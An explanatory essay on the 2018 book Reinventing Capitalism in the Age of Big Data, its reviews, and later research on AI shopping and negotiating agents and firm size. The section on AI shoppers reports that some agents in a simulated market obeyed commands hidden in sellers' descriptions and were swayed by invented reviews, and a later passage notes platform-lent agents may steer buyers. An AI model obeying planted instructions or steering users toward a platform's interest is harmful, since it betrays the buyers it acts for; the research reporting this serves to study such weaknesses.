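# Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data (2018): its argument and its record as a forecast

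## What does the book say, and how was it received?

*Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* is a 2018 book about markets, money and information technology by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge. The authors forecast that detailed data and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) will let buyers and sellers find each other by what they want, instead of mostly comparing prices as they have until now. As a result, they expect markets to take over work that companies now do internally, money to lose part of its function, and banks and investors to lose income and influence. They call the old order finance capitalism and the new one data capitalism.

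Mayer-Schönberger, an Austrian lawyer born in 1966, is professor of internet governance and regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute. He started a software company as a young man and later wrote the bestseller *Big Data* (2013) with Kenneth Cukier. Ramge is a German journalist who, when the book appeared, was technology correspondent of the business magazine *brand eins* and a contributing editor at *The Economist*. The Berlin publisher Econ first published the book in German in 2017 as *Das Digital*, with a subtitle that means "market, value creation and justice in data capitalism". John Murray published the British edition on 22 February 2018, and Basic Books published the American one five days later.

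### Two ways to coordinate people

The book's argument begins with human cooperation. According to Herkommer's *Datenkapitalismus statt Finanzkapitalismus?* (2018), a review of the German edition, the authors rank the ability to coordinate above the taming of fire and the invention of the wheel. Markets and firms are the two main ways people coordinate. In a market, information can pass from anyone to anyone, and all the participants decide for themselves. In a firm, information flows to the centre, "where leaders make the key decisions" (quoted in Reading the Markets, *Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge, Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, 2018).

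The book takes its theory of the market from Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist who asked how millions of strangers can coordinate their plans when each knows only a few of the relevant facts. His answer was the price. Suppose frost kills part of the Brazilian coffee crop and the price of coffee rises. A café owner in Leeds who has never heard of the frost orders a little less coffee and promotes tea, while a grower in Vietnam plants more coffee. Both have adjusted in the right direction, and the price was all they needed to know. Economists use the term "price signal" for the information a price carries about scarcity and demand.

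The British economist Ronald Coase worked on the opposite puzzle. If prices coordinate people so well, why do companies exist, where staff follow a manager's instructions and nobody quotes a price for each task? Coase's explanation was that using a market has costs. The café owner could hire a new barista every morning, but each time she would have to find one, agree the pay, and make sure the person turned up and could work the machine. The costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them are called transaction costs, and a permanent job avoids most of them. On this reasoning, a firm should grow while it is cheaper to do things inside than to arrange them outside, and shrink when outside dealings become cheap. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge think outside dealings are about to become very cheap.

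### From richer data to weaker money

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge (2018) set out their full argument in the first chapter of *De data-economie*, the Dutch translation. They treat price as an ingenious workaround. For most of history, detailed information was hard and expensive to share in a marketplace, so people condensed what they knew into a price, which lost the detail. James Surowiecki, reviewing the book in strategy+business' *Best Business Books 2018* (2018), writes that the lost details include how strongly people want a thing, what they would have preferred instead, and even how much they would have been willing to pay.

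The opening chapter's evidence for this weakness is anecdotal. When the auction site eBay turned 20 in 2015, it had 160 million active users, but its management was worried. Yahoo owned a large stake in the Chinese marketplace Alibaba, and for a time the stock market valued all of Yahoo at less than that stake, which implied that the rest of the company had negative value. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge read both cases as failures of price, but neither case proves much. They concede that others blame eBay's management and bad luck, and an investor who expected Yahoo to pay heavy tax on selling the stake would have had a sound reason to value the shares lower. Their positive example, BlaBlaCar, is more useful. This ride-sharing service, founded in France, lets drivers set a price only within a narrow band and gives both sides plenty of other information, including how talkative the driver is.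 Millions of people a month were using it to find rides.

BlaBlaCar is an early and specialised case of what the authors call a data-rich market, one that matches buyers and sellers on many attributes and preferences rather than mainly on price. They acknowledge that the idea is not new, since Thomas Malone of MIT and his colleagues foresaw "electronic markets" in 1987, but they argue that three techniques have now become good enough to use. Faster computers and networks are necessary but not sufficient. High-frequency traders already exchange prices in milliseconds, and a price leaves out just as much information when it arrives sooner.

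- A data ontology is a shared set of categories for describing goods, without which a machine ends up comparing apples with pears. Li (2018), in *Book review*, notes that the authors expect the categories to emerge in time from the data itself.
- A matching algorithm pairs buyers with sellers according to their preferences. Sorting offers by price is trivial, but weighing them on twenty attributes at once defeats most people.
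- Adaptive systems learn what a person wants by watching what that person does, since few people can give a full and accurate list of their own wishes.

Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge give the example of a woman buying a frying pan. Software on her phone finds that her last pan was for an induction hob and that she gave it a lukewarm review, from which it infers that she cares about the coating and would like a ceramic one. It searches the sellers, considers the carbon footprint of delivery, and negotiates a discount in return for immediate payment by bank transfer. She approves the purchase with one click. Software that searches, negotiates or buys on a person's behalf is now called an AI agent, and this passage describes one fairly well. The buyer decides how much to delegate. The authors suggest that she might let the system book a ride without asking her, but would choose a new job herself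 from the vacancies it found.

Better markets need not harm companies if companies can use the same tools equally well, but the authors argue that they can't, or can't easily. Information inside a company flows towards the top, and to benefit fully from rich data the company would have to rebuild itself around a different flow. Two partial remedies are to automate some of managers' decisions or to bring market-like arrangements inside the firm. The authors think either may help for some years, but neither will stop the firm's slow loss of importance. Morris (2018), in *Why Big Data Could Create Big Problems in the Stock Market*, retells one of their examples, a cluster of tiny workshops in Chongqing, China, that built cheap, decent motorcycles with no central coordination and took a great deal of business from Honda. Surowiecki argues more generally that the case for making a car part in-house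 gets weaker if thousands of suppliers can make it and a buyer can vet them all and strike a deal with a click.

The last step in the argument concerns money and has two parts. One follows from the first claim. If people no longer depend on price to learn what is on offer, money stops being the main carrier of information and becomes "just another means of payment", in the words of CFA Institute's *The Era of Big Data Capitalism* (2019). Capital also loses some of its standing, because a large balance sheet has served partly as a sign that a business is trustworthy, and data can show that more directly. The other part is that the authors expect the supply of money for investment to grow while fewer companies seek it, so that returns fall. In the passages that Reading the Markets quotes, they describe a severe, probably one-time devaluation of people's holdings, after which capital should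 hold its new, lower value.

These links are not equally strong. Data could improve matching, as the first claim holds, without causing the firm to decline, because large companies might keep most of the benefit. The authors see part of this danger. They warn that a market dependent on data and machine learning is unusually exposed to concentration, because everyone may end up relying on the same few data sets and algorithms, and a mistake in one would spread everywhere. They also warn that ruthless companies or radical governments could take control of such a system and damage both democracy and the economy. Their worry stems from what they call the feedback effect, in which more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts still more users. They propose a progressive data-sharing mandate, which would require firms above a market-share threshold to share data with competitors,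 and to share more as their market share grows. strategy+business calls it "the great paradox" of the book that the development supposed to weaken the corporation also gives extraordinary power to a few corporations.

Although the shift involves a lot of machine learning, the authors call it "a revival of the market instead of the rise of artificial intelligence", in a passage quoted in *From Money to Data*, a review in the International Monetary Fund's magazine *Finance & Development*. They see it this way because they think the benefit comes from decentralised choice and would disappear if one central system used the same data to decide for everybody. Li reports that in the final chapter the authors reject the old hope, revived by AI, that machines will end scarcity and make markets unnecessary. They argue that time will stay scarce, so people will always have to choose, and that good software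 can make the tedious choices for them and leave them the ones they enjoy. The preference for markets also shapes the policy chapters, where the authors favour data sharing, and tax relief for firms that share data, over heavier taxes on capital.

### The publisher's forecast and the authors'

Basic Books advertised a bolder prediction than the one in the first chapter. Its parent company's catalogue page, Hachette's *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018), claims that data will "make cash, banks, and big companies obsolete". It also predicts that small groups and individuals who make markets will replace the giants: "think Uber instead of Ford, or Airbnb instead of Hyatt". These examples are strange because Uber and Airbnb are big companies. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Book Launch* (2018) still used the "obsolete" line to announce Mayer-Schönberger's own talk on 28 February.

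In the chapter, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge say that the firm will survive the shift in a smaller role, that people will go on using money, and that price will remain valuable information as one criterion among several. They say banks will quickly have to find a new focus for large parts of their business, because younger financial technology companies are already competing for their customers. Financial Mail's *Is big data a big deal?* quotes the most cautious wording, that data flows will "replace, or at the very least complement, the informational role of money". Publishers elsewhere stayed closer to this cautious wording. The British blurb, on the Oxford Internet Institute's *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018), describes the firm as "no longer predominant", and the German one, in Schweitzer's *Das Digital*, gives money and banks a subordinate role.

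Some of the boldness comes from the authors themselves rather than a marketing department. They wrote, "Finance capitalism will be as old-fashioned as Flower Power." Kirkus Reviews (2017) took the book to forecast that many banks will be gone by the late 2020s, and Morris took it to forecast a "Great Adjustment" that wipes out the returns on shares. Li, a careful reader, understood it to predict that centralised firms would fade away in the long run. So the book contains a strong forecast and a weak one. The weak one, that data will complement price, is hard to get wrong, because data already did so in 2018 whenever Amazon recommended a product. The testable claims are those about direction and size: that price will matter less than other information, that firms will lose ground to markets, and that banks and investors will do markedly worse.

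### The reviews of 2018

Reviewers mostly liked the book, though several who liked it did not believe its larger predictions. Surowiecki named it the year's best business book on technology and innovation. He also granted that the predicted decline of the corporation looked absurd at a time when big companies were more profitable than ever, and he thought the data-sharing mandate was unlikely to become law. Without the mandate or serious antitrust action, he expected the data economy to change little.

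Michael Schrage, a research fellow at the MIT Sloan School of Management, reviewed the book in *Finance & Development* and praised it as a rare popular work on the future that takes economics seriously. He found that it uses the ideas of Hayek, Coase and Alvin Roth, who won a Nobel prize for work on market design, in its argument, where a lesser book would only have mentioned their names. He also thought the proposals for regulating the dominant data companies were thoughtful. But he complained of "an overweening Western bias". China, India and Africa get only a cursory look, and the authors do not consider that countries might fight over data as readily as they trade in it. He was right that this is more than a gap in coverage, since the book's optimism depends on data moving freely between trading partners. If governments treat data as a strategic asset, the markets built on it will not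 extend across borders.

David Leonhardt wrote about the book for the *New York Times* in June 2018, focusing on the dangers and remedies it discusses. In the lines that Hachette reprints, he credits the authors with "several intriguing ideas" for limiting the excesses of data-rich capitalism. He added that those ideas would get little hearing in Washington at the time, but that the shift to an information economy would outlast the administration and some later government would want to keep the best of modern capitalism and restrain the worst. Because publishers choose praise to reprint, these lines show what Leonhardt valued but may leave out any doubts he had.

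Wenlong Li, then a doctoral researcher in law at the University of Edinburgh, reviewed the book chapter by chapter in the law and technology journal *SCRIPTed*. He found the case that data capitalism is emerging convincing, but thought the book lacked an account of how markets fail, which he attributed to the authors' strong advocacy of markets. The book's data-sharing scheme and proposed tax payable in data resemble the right to data portability, which European law had just created in the General Data Protection Regulation. Li objected that the book neither connects its proposals to existing law nor explains how they would work in practice. His example was interoperability, meaning whether one company's systems can use another's data. The objection is fair, because the book's main safeguard is to make companies hand data to their rivals.

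The more critical reviews focused on money and justice. The reviewer at Reading the Markets enjoyed the book but was unconvinced by its hypothesis about finance capital, and Financial Mail's reviewer could not see how money would stop being the primary basis of economic activity. Herkommer, writing in the Austrian journal *Wirtschaft und Gesellschaft*, pointed out that the dominant digital companies, such as Amazon and Google, were classic hierarchies, not the open, decentralised market of the book's theory. He acknowledged that the authors discuss this problem but said they do not resolve it. He also accused them of ignoring data protection, arguing that data cannot circulate the way money does if privacy law limits what companies may do with it. He thought the German subtitle promised justice in data capitalism but the book had no solid proposal for achieving it. Evgeny Morozov raised a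 more basic objection from the left. In *The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data*, published in New Left Review, he held Mayer-Schönberger partly responsible for the dream of "salvation through data".

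## Can data and matching algorithms do the work of prices?

A hotel guest may care about quiet, the beds, the breakfast and the walk to the station, but she offers the hotel only a sum of money. Two guests with opposite tastes can offer the same sum, and the hotel can't tell why either chose it. This compression of preferences into one number is the core of Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge's case against price. Leonhardt (2018), in *What Data Has Done to Capitalism*, describes having this problem himself. His family of five needs a suite with four beds and two bedrooms, but hotel search engines rarely show a room's layout, so he chooses by price and hopes the room will suit them. He would happily pay a bit more for the right one.

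Li separates two faults that the book finds in price. Price loses detail, and people still misread it, because a simpler signal is easier to read but doesn't make them better at deciding. For example, they mistake a price ending in nine for a bargain. Mayer-Schönberger told the Masters of Data podcast that price is "just a crutch", and that people buy things they don't need because they look cheap.

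*Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* extends the argument to financial markets, predicting that richer data will make bubbles less frequent. Business Standard's *The mystery of 'data capitalism'* calls this idea bizarre and asks whether the 2000s were not more data-rich than the 1630s, the decade of the Dutch tulip craze. That reply seems fair, because investors in shares already have more data than almost any other buyers, and they disagree mostly about the future, for which nobody has data. The case for data-rich markets is stronger for rooms, rides and frying pans, where the missing facts exist but the buyer can't get them.

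### The three components

Leonhardt's hotel problem is a failure of the first component, the data ontology. Every hotel knows how many bedrooms its suites have, but a search engine cannot filter by bedrooms unless there is a shared category for them. On the podcast, Mayer-Schönberger used the same idea to explain why Amazon overtook eBay. He said both had plenty of goods, but shoppers could find the right one much more easily on Amazon. This is probably part of the reason, although Amazon's warehouses and fast delivery must have helped too. Machine learning makes the categories easier to build. The technique that lets a phone find every photo of a beach can also sort pictures of dresses, and software can now propose better categories than the ones people started with.

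A matching algorithm then compares the goods with what the buyer wants. In its simplest form, it gives each attribute a weight and adds up a score. A ride might gain points for leaving at the right time and having a talkative driver, and lose points for each extra euro. On BlaBlaCar, drivers and riders report how chatty they are, so the software can compare them. Price remains in the formula as one weighted term among many.

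People are bad at stating those weights, so the third component is machine learning that infers preferences. The frying-pan assistant, for example, learns what the buyer cares about from her old review. Mayer-Schönberger compares such a system to a personal shopper who has known the client for years, and says that Amazon's recommendations supposedly bring in a third of its revenue. But a record that someone bought the cheapest pan does not show whether she liked it or was short of money that month. None of the three components helps much when a seller lies about the pan, and Li notes that matching algorithms cannot remove unequal information from every market.

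The book's boldest claim about a market where all three work well is that buyers and sellers "no longer use price as the primary conveyor of information" (quoted in Finance & Development, 2018). On the podcast, Mayer-Schönberger made a milder claim, that price is "just one of many categories". His students choose a hotel by Wi-Fi, nearby bars, reviews and the look of the street, and check the price only late in the process. But the order in which students check things is a poor guide to their importance, since someone who checks the price last can still reject the room because of it.

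### Two buyers and one good room

In a hypothetical example, a hotel has two rooms left, and two buyers want one room each.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $100 | $120 |
| Worth to buyer 1 | $110 | $170 |
| Worth to buyer 2 | $105 | $200 |

If buyer 1 looks only at the price, he takes room A and gains $10, the difference between what the room is worth to him and what he pays. With good data, he would see that room B suits him much better and would gain $50 by choosing it. So far the book's argument holds, and the improvement is large. But buyer 2 also has good data, and she would gain $80 from room B and only $5 from room A, so both buyers want room B.

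Suppose the hotel raises the price of B. Above $160, buyer 1 gains less than $10 from B and goes back to A. Buyer 2 stays with B until it costs $195. At any price between $160 and $195, the buyers pick different rooms, and B goes to the person who values it most. The rooms are then worth $310 to their occupants, compared with $275 if the buyers swapped. The data improved each buyer's choice, but the hotel still needed a way to ration the better room.

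A computer that knew all four valuations could reach the same result without a price, but the valuations are hard to get. If the rooms cost the same whatever anyone says, both buyers have a reason to exaggerate how much they want B, while a buyer who has to pay $165 for it does not. The computer could try to infer the valuations from past behaviour, but one of the best clues to how much people value a room is what they have paid for other rooms.

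Some markets ration without prices. Organ exchanges use algorithms to match donors with patients because nobody may sell a kidney, but somebody must still decide who comes first, for example the sickest patient or the one who has waited longest. BlaBlaCar also limits the role of price. Reading the Markets quotes the book as saying that "with less opportunity for negotiating on price", riders are more likely to consider other information. Price therefore matters less on BlaBlaCar partly because the company limits it. If three people want the last seat on a Friday evening and the driver cannot charge much more, the seat goes to whoever books first or whomever the driver likes best. Chattiness scores may help the driver choose, but they don't add seats, and a capped price gives other drivers less reason to offer them.

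### Morozov's objection

In his 2019 essay in New Left Review, Evgeny Morozov argues that Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge went wrong earlier, in their reading of Hayek. They credit him with the view that two people who negotiate put everything they know into one price, which a better channel for information could then make unnecessary. Morozov answers that Hayek thought prices came out of countless decisions by people who mostly never meet, not out of a conversation between two parties.

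Morozov also says that Hayek admired prices for letting people get by without knowledge, rather than for carrying it. The café owner in Leeds, for example, never needs to hear of the frost. Morozov suggests that Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" should have had "Non-Use" in its title. He compares the price system to an aerial photograph of a battle, which records where everyone stands, including those who are there by mistake.

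Such a thin signal is enough, Morozov continues, only because other parts of capitalism supply what it leaves out. People in a market share habits and aims, such as cutting costs to survive, so they know roughly how others will respond when a price changes. They also learn about goods and sellers long before they buy. Hayek wrote about advertising, the press and word of mouth, and he described competition as largely a contest for "reputation or goodwill". Morozov calls this a knowledge system that has always worked alongside the price system. Online ratings make it faster and more formal. On this account, *Reinventing Capitalism* mistakes the knowledge system for something new that is replacing prices.

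He traces the mistake to neoclassical economics, whose simplest models assume that everyone already knows everything and leave out the period when people find things out. If a theory includes only the information in prices, any other information seems revolutionary.

The objection succeeds against the strong claim, that data takes over from price. The room example supports the same conclusion, because learning more about a room and deciding who gets it are separate tasks. A perfect description of every coffee bean on sale in Leeds would not give the café owner a reason to use less coffee, but a higher price would. Morozov's argument has much less force against the weaker claim, that data complements price. If reputation and advertising always mattered, a large improvement in them could matter a great deal, and we can't learn the size of that improvement from Hayek. Morozov accepts that the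 digital versions improve on the old ones.

### What phones did for the fishermen of Kerala

The book also uses a well-known case from the Indian state of Kerala. In Leonhardt's retelling, a data-rich market transformed the fishing business there because fishermen with mobile phones could find out which markets were short of fish. The evidence, from Jensen's *The Digital Provide* (2007), is unusually good.

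Jensen surveyed 300 sardine-fishing units at 15 beach markets every week from September 1996 to May 2001. Before phones arrived, crews at sea could not find out prices at other markets and had time to visit only one, so nearly all sold at their home market. On one January morning in 1997, the crews of eleven boats at Badagara found no buyers and threw their fish away. At markets within 15 kilometres, where sardines cost almost 10 rupees a kilogram, 27 buyers were about to go home with nothing.

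Mobile service reached three stretches of the coast at different times, in 1997, 1998 and 2000, so Jensen could compare places that had just got phones with places still waiting for them. In each region the change came within weeks, and the regions without phones carried on much as before. These were his main results:

- The typical spread of prices between markets fell from 60–70% of the average price to 15% or less.
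- Before phones, between 5% and 8% of fishermen failed to sell their catch on an average day. Afterwards that fell to zero.
- Fishermen's profits rose by 8% on average, and consumers paid 4% less.

All this supports the authors' general belief that markets work better when information is easier to get, but not the idea that information replaces price. Jensen describes fishermen calling several buyers from the boat, in effect holding an auction by phone, and agreeing on a price before they landed. The calls were mostly about prices, since one kilogram of sardines is much like another and there was little else to match on. After the phones arrived, prices guided the boats far better than they had before, which fits Hayek's account of how prices coordinate markets.

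Srinivasan and Burrell (2015), in *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists*, found no reason to reject Jensen's central result after three months of fieldwork in Kerala in 2012, including 80 formal interviews. But they found that the result depended on local conditions. Cooperatives and earlier reforms had left fishermen in northern Kerala free to sell where they liked, whereas a fisherman who must sell to his lender gains little from hearing of a better price down the coast. Only certain kinds of trader regularly used their phones to check prices. Most people in the trade valued phones more for keeping up business relationships, coordinating work and getting help in an emergency. Phones therefore carried plenty of information besides price, but that information did not make prices converge.

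### AI agents as shoppers

The frying-pan assistant was imaginary in 2018. Researchers can now test software much like it, and Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, come close to a direct test of the authors' claim. Working mainly at Microsoft, they built a simulated market in which AI agents representing customers search for restaurants or contractors, exchange messages with agents representing the businesses, and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain from a purchase is

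*gain = value × fit − price*

where fit is 1 if the business offers every item and amenity the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Data settle the fit, and price settles which of the suitable businesses is best.

Even with an ordinary keyword search, agents running on the leading commercial models served their customers better than a rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu, because the rule ignored amenities such as parking. When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result. This supports the idea that buyers do better with richer information than by shopping on price alone.

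The agents were much worse at using a lot of information. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to do little reasoning) and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. They chose the first offer that arrived in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. A restaurant selling to such agents would gain more by replying faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices. Some models were also misled by invented awards and reviews, or followed commands hidden in a business's description, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this.

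In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues showed AI shopping agents a mock web page with eight versions of a product, such as toothpaste or a washing machine, and randomly varied the price, rating, number of reviews, badges and position on the page. The agents still responded to price, and a 1% increase cut the chance of a sale by roughly 1.6% to 2.2%, similar to estimates for human shoppers.

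But the AI models' choices also depended on other things, including some that give no information about the product. The study's statistical model can be used to convert each influence into money. If a badge adds *b* to a product's appeal, and appeal falls by *p* times the logarithm of the price, the seller can multiply the price by *e*^(*b*/*p*) without losing customers. For Claude Sonnet 4 and the badge "Overall Pick", *b* was 1.060 and *p* was 1.623, so the badge offset a 92% price increase. Moving a product from the bottom row of the page to the top offset about a doubling of the price with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

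Allouah and colleagues tested whether a good data ontology would cure this by giving the agents a clean list instead of a page to look at, but rank and badges still affected their choices. Telling the agents to ignore position did not help much either. When one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, GPT-4o failed to pick it more than a quarter of the time. These error rates are probably out of date, since all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier and the newer ones made fewer such mistakes. But what sells may still depend on which model does the shopping. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top and shifted sales between products.

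### Bargaining agents and personal prices

The assistant in the book also haggles, and more recent tests have measured how well models do this. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), 18 models each ran a simulated online business for a year and bargained with its suppliers. On a scale where accepting the first quote scores 0.50, Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.81 and Kimi K2.6 worst with 0.60. No model got a supplier to sell at cost. Almost every completed negotiation with an honest supplier ended in a deal, so good agents differed from bad ones in the price they got.

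A more capable agent does not always get its owner a better price. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared two models as buyers in a supply chain. The weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, earned $3,349 per sensible deal, while GPT-5.2 earned only $2,059 because it tended to split the gains more evenly. GPT-4o-mini also failed to close some deals and lost money on others, but it still came out ahead, averaging $2,782. Two companies could pay different prices for the same part because they use different software.

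Scarcity makes bargaining harder still, since a deal is worth little if the other side can find a better one. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) includes this risk in a tournament between several kinds of negotiating software. Pairs of agents first agree on a price, and a matching algorithm may then discard their deal in favour of a better one elsewhere. Price and matching are therefore two parts of the same problem in the tournament, which is closer to the room example than to one replacing the other.

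Individual bargaining can also raise the price a buyer pays, a possibility the frying-pan story leaves out. In that story, the buyer gets a discount because the seller learns that she will pay at once. This is a personalised price, meaning one that depends on what the seller knows about the buyer, and here it favours her. Suppose the hotel in the earlier example charges everyone $100 for room A and $165 for room B. Buyer 1 takes A and gains $10, buyer 2 takes B and gains $35, and the hotel collects $265. If the hotel's data reveal what each room is worth to each buyer, it can charge buyer 1 $109 for A and buyer 2 $199 for B, as long as it does not offer either of them the other room cheaply. The rooms still have prices and the same buyers get the same rooms, but the hotel now collects $308 and each buyer gains only $1.

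Uber's fares, which rise and fall with demand, are a related case, although such fares need not depend on who the rider is. Morozov considers the argument that Uber shows information replacing prices, and replies that the old taxi fares were rigid because the law required the same rate for everyone, whatever the driver knew. Uber's data allowed fares to reflect conditions such as demand on a rainy Saturday night, which the fixed fares did not.

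*Diversity and Accountability in Data-Rich Markets*, a book chapter that makes the same case against price, acknowledges a benefit of the old system: people often kept the details of their preferences private because they shared them only in condensed form. It answers that online markets have also made sellers more transparent to buyers, which public debate tends to overlook. Both points are true, and which matters more depends largely on competition. A hotel that knows buyer 2 would pay $200 cannot charge her $199 if a similar room across the street costs $130 and her software finds it. She has much less protection if the same company runs the search, advises her and sells the room.

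## Does data-rich trade shrink firms or enlarge a few of them?

*Reinventing Capitalism* forecasts that firms in general will lose ground to markets as transaction costs fall, but also that the feedback effect will make a few firms dangerously powerful. A company that runs the search, advises the buyer and sells her the room seems to fit the second forecast better than the first.

### Make or buy

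Suppose a chain of cafés bakes its own cakes. Each cake costs $2.00 to bake and another $0.40 to manage, which covers rotas, supervision and ordering flour. An outside bakery would charge $1.90, but finding a reliable one, agreeing terms and checking deliveries would add $0.80. The chain bakes its own because $2.40 is less than $2.70. If software cuts the cost of dealing with outsiders to $0.20, a bought cake costs $2.10 and the chain closes its kitchen. The authors expected many companies to face this choice for one task after another.

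*Reinventing Capitalism* describes two remedies for companies. One is to automate managers' decisions to reduce the $0.40, and the other is to create an internal market in which teams choose their own partners and projects. Li notes that the authors favour neither and suggest that the best course may combine them. The internal market is the odder remedy, because the chain has little reason to own a kitchen that has to compete for its orders with every bakery in town.

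AI agents have renewed economists' interest in Coase. In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out that agents may soon learn prices, negotiate, write contracts and check compliance at almost no cost. They therefore expect large shifts in what firms make and what they buy. An agent can also start early and bargain with many sellers at once, since its time costs little. But savings for one side can raise costs for the other. When AI makes it easy to tailor job applications, employers receive far more of them and have to spend more on screening.

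*Going Headless?* (2026) applies the theory to companies that sell AI services for one field, such as accounting or law. Customers used to buy a ready-made bundle because connecting separate parts and handling the errors cost more than the seller's premium. Once an agent can connect the parts cheaply, customers will pay mainly for what is hard for the agent to assemble. *The Headless Firm* (2026) extends the argument to firms in general, adding that knowledge now goes out of date faster, so a wide range of in-house skills costs more to maintain. It also argues that some firms will stay whole, because moving years of company records to another system is expensive, and because a supplier that builds equipment for a single customer can be exploited by that customer unless the two merge.

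### AI also makes big firms cheaper to run

The café chain closed its kitchen because its transaction costs fell and its management costs didn't. If AI also cuts the cost of managing each cake from $0.40 to $0.05, baking one costs $2.05 and the chain reopens the kitchen. So lower transaction costs shrink firms only if they fall by more than management costs do.

Hadfield and Koh (2025) argue in *An Economy of AI Agents* that the usual limits on a firm's size exist because firms are made of people. People can pass on only part of what they know, and many work less hard when nobody is watching. A firm can copy an AI agent along with whatever it has learned, and may be able to design it not to shirk. They describe a model in which the cost of keeping unrelated skills in one firm falls gradually, but the economy shifts suddenly from many specialist firms to a few large ones that span industries.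 They add that these large firms need not have market power.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out when central control wins, using a café franchise as one of their examples. Let *λ* be the factor by which a local manager's effort yields more when headquarters runs the cafés together. Let *α* be the fraction of her effort's ordinary yield that she could get without headquarters. If there are *N* similar cafés and headquarters can keep track of *K* of them, central ownership is sure to produce more when

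*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and *α* at 0.2, a headquarters that can follow only 50 needs a *λ* above 2.4. If AI lets it follow all 100, it needs a *λ* above only about 1.2. The result assumes that the manager can pass her knowledge of the neighbourhood to headquarters. If she can't, it is better in the model to leave her in control of the café, which was Hayek's view. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI is turning more and more of that knowledge into data.

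Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies' headquarters sent each branch instructions on when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop businesses' share of American retail sales and jobs fell from roughly half to a third. Small shops clearly lost ground even as information became cheaper, but other advantages of size must have contributed, and these figures end long before AI agents.

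In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb replies that headquarters has know-how of its own, in marketing, supply chains and forecasting. AI could give that know-how to the café owner, who might then leave the franchise. He cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He also points to the many small businesses that rent their logistics, payments and analytics from Amazon or Shopify and make their own decisions. I think this best shows how the first forecast could come true, but it also fits the second, since Amazon decides which of those sellers a shopper sees first.

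### Scale, network and feedback effects

The book separates three advantages of being big. The scale effect lowers costs, as when Ford could build each Model T more cheaply as it sold more of them. The network effect makes a service more useful as other people join, as with telephones and Facebook. The feedback effect improves the product because the company learns from what its users do. Writing for the IMF (2025), Mayer-Schönberger gives the example of Google's spellchecker, trained some 20 years ago on billions of users' typing errors. Unlike Facebook's gain from a new member, this improvement depended on Google's engineers recording the errors and learning from them.

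In *Regulating the Feedback Effect*, Mayer-Schönberger fears the advantage large firms get from feedback data more than their older advantages. Large firms have long had lower costs, but a newcomer with a better idea could still overtake them, as Google overtook Yahoo and Facebook overtook MySpace. If improvements come from feedback data, the largest firm also improves fastest, and newcomers lose their main way of overtaking it. He foresees "an unprecedented impulse towards larger and more powerful firms".

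The growth of a few large firms conflicts less than it seems to with the decline of the firm. In their 2018 article *A Big Choice for Big Tech*, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge observe that Amazon and Apple's app store differ from earlier giants because they are themselves markets. Chongqing's small workshops could take business from Honda and still sell every motorcycle through one website. Production would then be spread across many firms, while a single company matched buyers with sellers.

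The forecasts conflict over who decides. The book prefers markets because all participants choose for themselves, but the article compares the big platforms to central planning, since one company filters and ranks everybody's options. Amazon also competes with the merchants on its site by selling its own batteries and food. Markets' gains over firms would mean little if a few firms owned those markets, so the book's first forecast depends on somebody limiting the feedback effect.

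AI agents could help or make this worse, depending on who supplies them. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish an agent the buyer brings from a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the platform lends her. Her own agent can compare Amazon with Walmart. The platform's agent may know the site better, but it may also steer her towards what suits the platform. A platform might also shut out other agents.

### A whole market with one faulty assistant

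Mayer-Schönberger's second worry is that shoppers who follow the same assistant will all make the same mistake, which could happen even if every platform were honest. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each have a one-in-ten chance of choosing badly. If they rely on their own judgement, about 100 of them make mistakes, mostly different ones, and the market keeps working. If they all follow one assistant that fails one time in ten, all 1,000 make the same mistake when it fails and none do otherwise. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a good seller could lose nearly all its customers at once.

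Mayer-Schönberger compares this to discovering that your car has a faulty brake when everyone else's car has the same one. A fault in an app store's recommendations, for instance, could lead hundreds of millions of people to download useless or harmful apps. The platform is at risk too, but it can't stop using the assistant without falling behind its competitors.

Hadfield and Koh raise the same problem for AI agents that are copies of one another. The agents' mistakes may not cancel out, in which case prices would stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh mention the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when about $1 trillion of stock market value vanished in 15 minutes and automated trading probably made the fall worse. The parallel is only partial, because many different programs were trading. The Gemini update that shifted sales between products is a smaller but closer parallel.

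### The data-sharing mandate

Breaking up the giants would not solve either problem, in the authors' view. Each piece would have less data to learn from, and the feedback effect would soon produce a new giant. Their progressive data-sharing mandate leaves the companies whole and works as follows:

- The duty to share starts at, say, 10% of a market.
- Each company above that threshold removes personal identifiers and selects the records at random, so that it can't hand over only the useless ones.
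- Competitors fetch the data directly from the company's computers. The regulator measures market shares and enforces access, but does not run the exchange.
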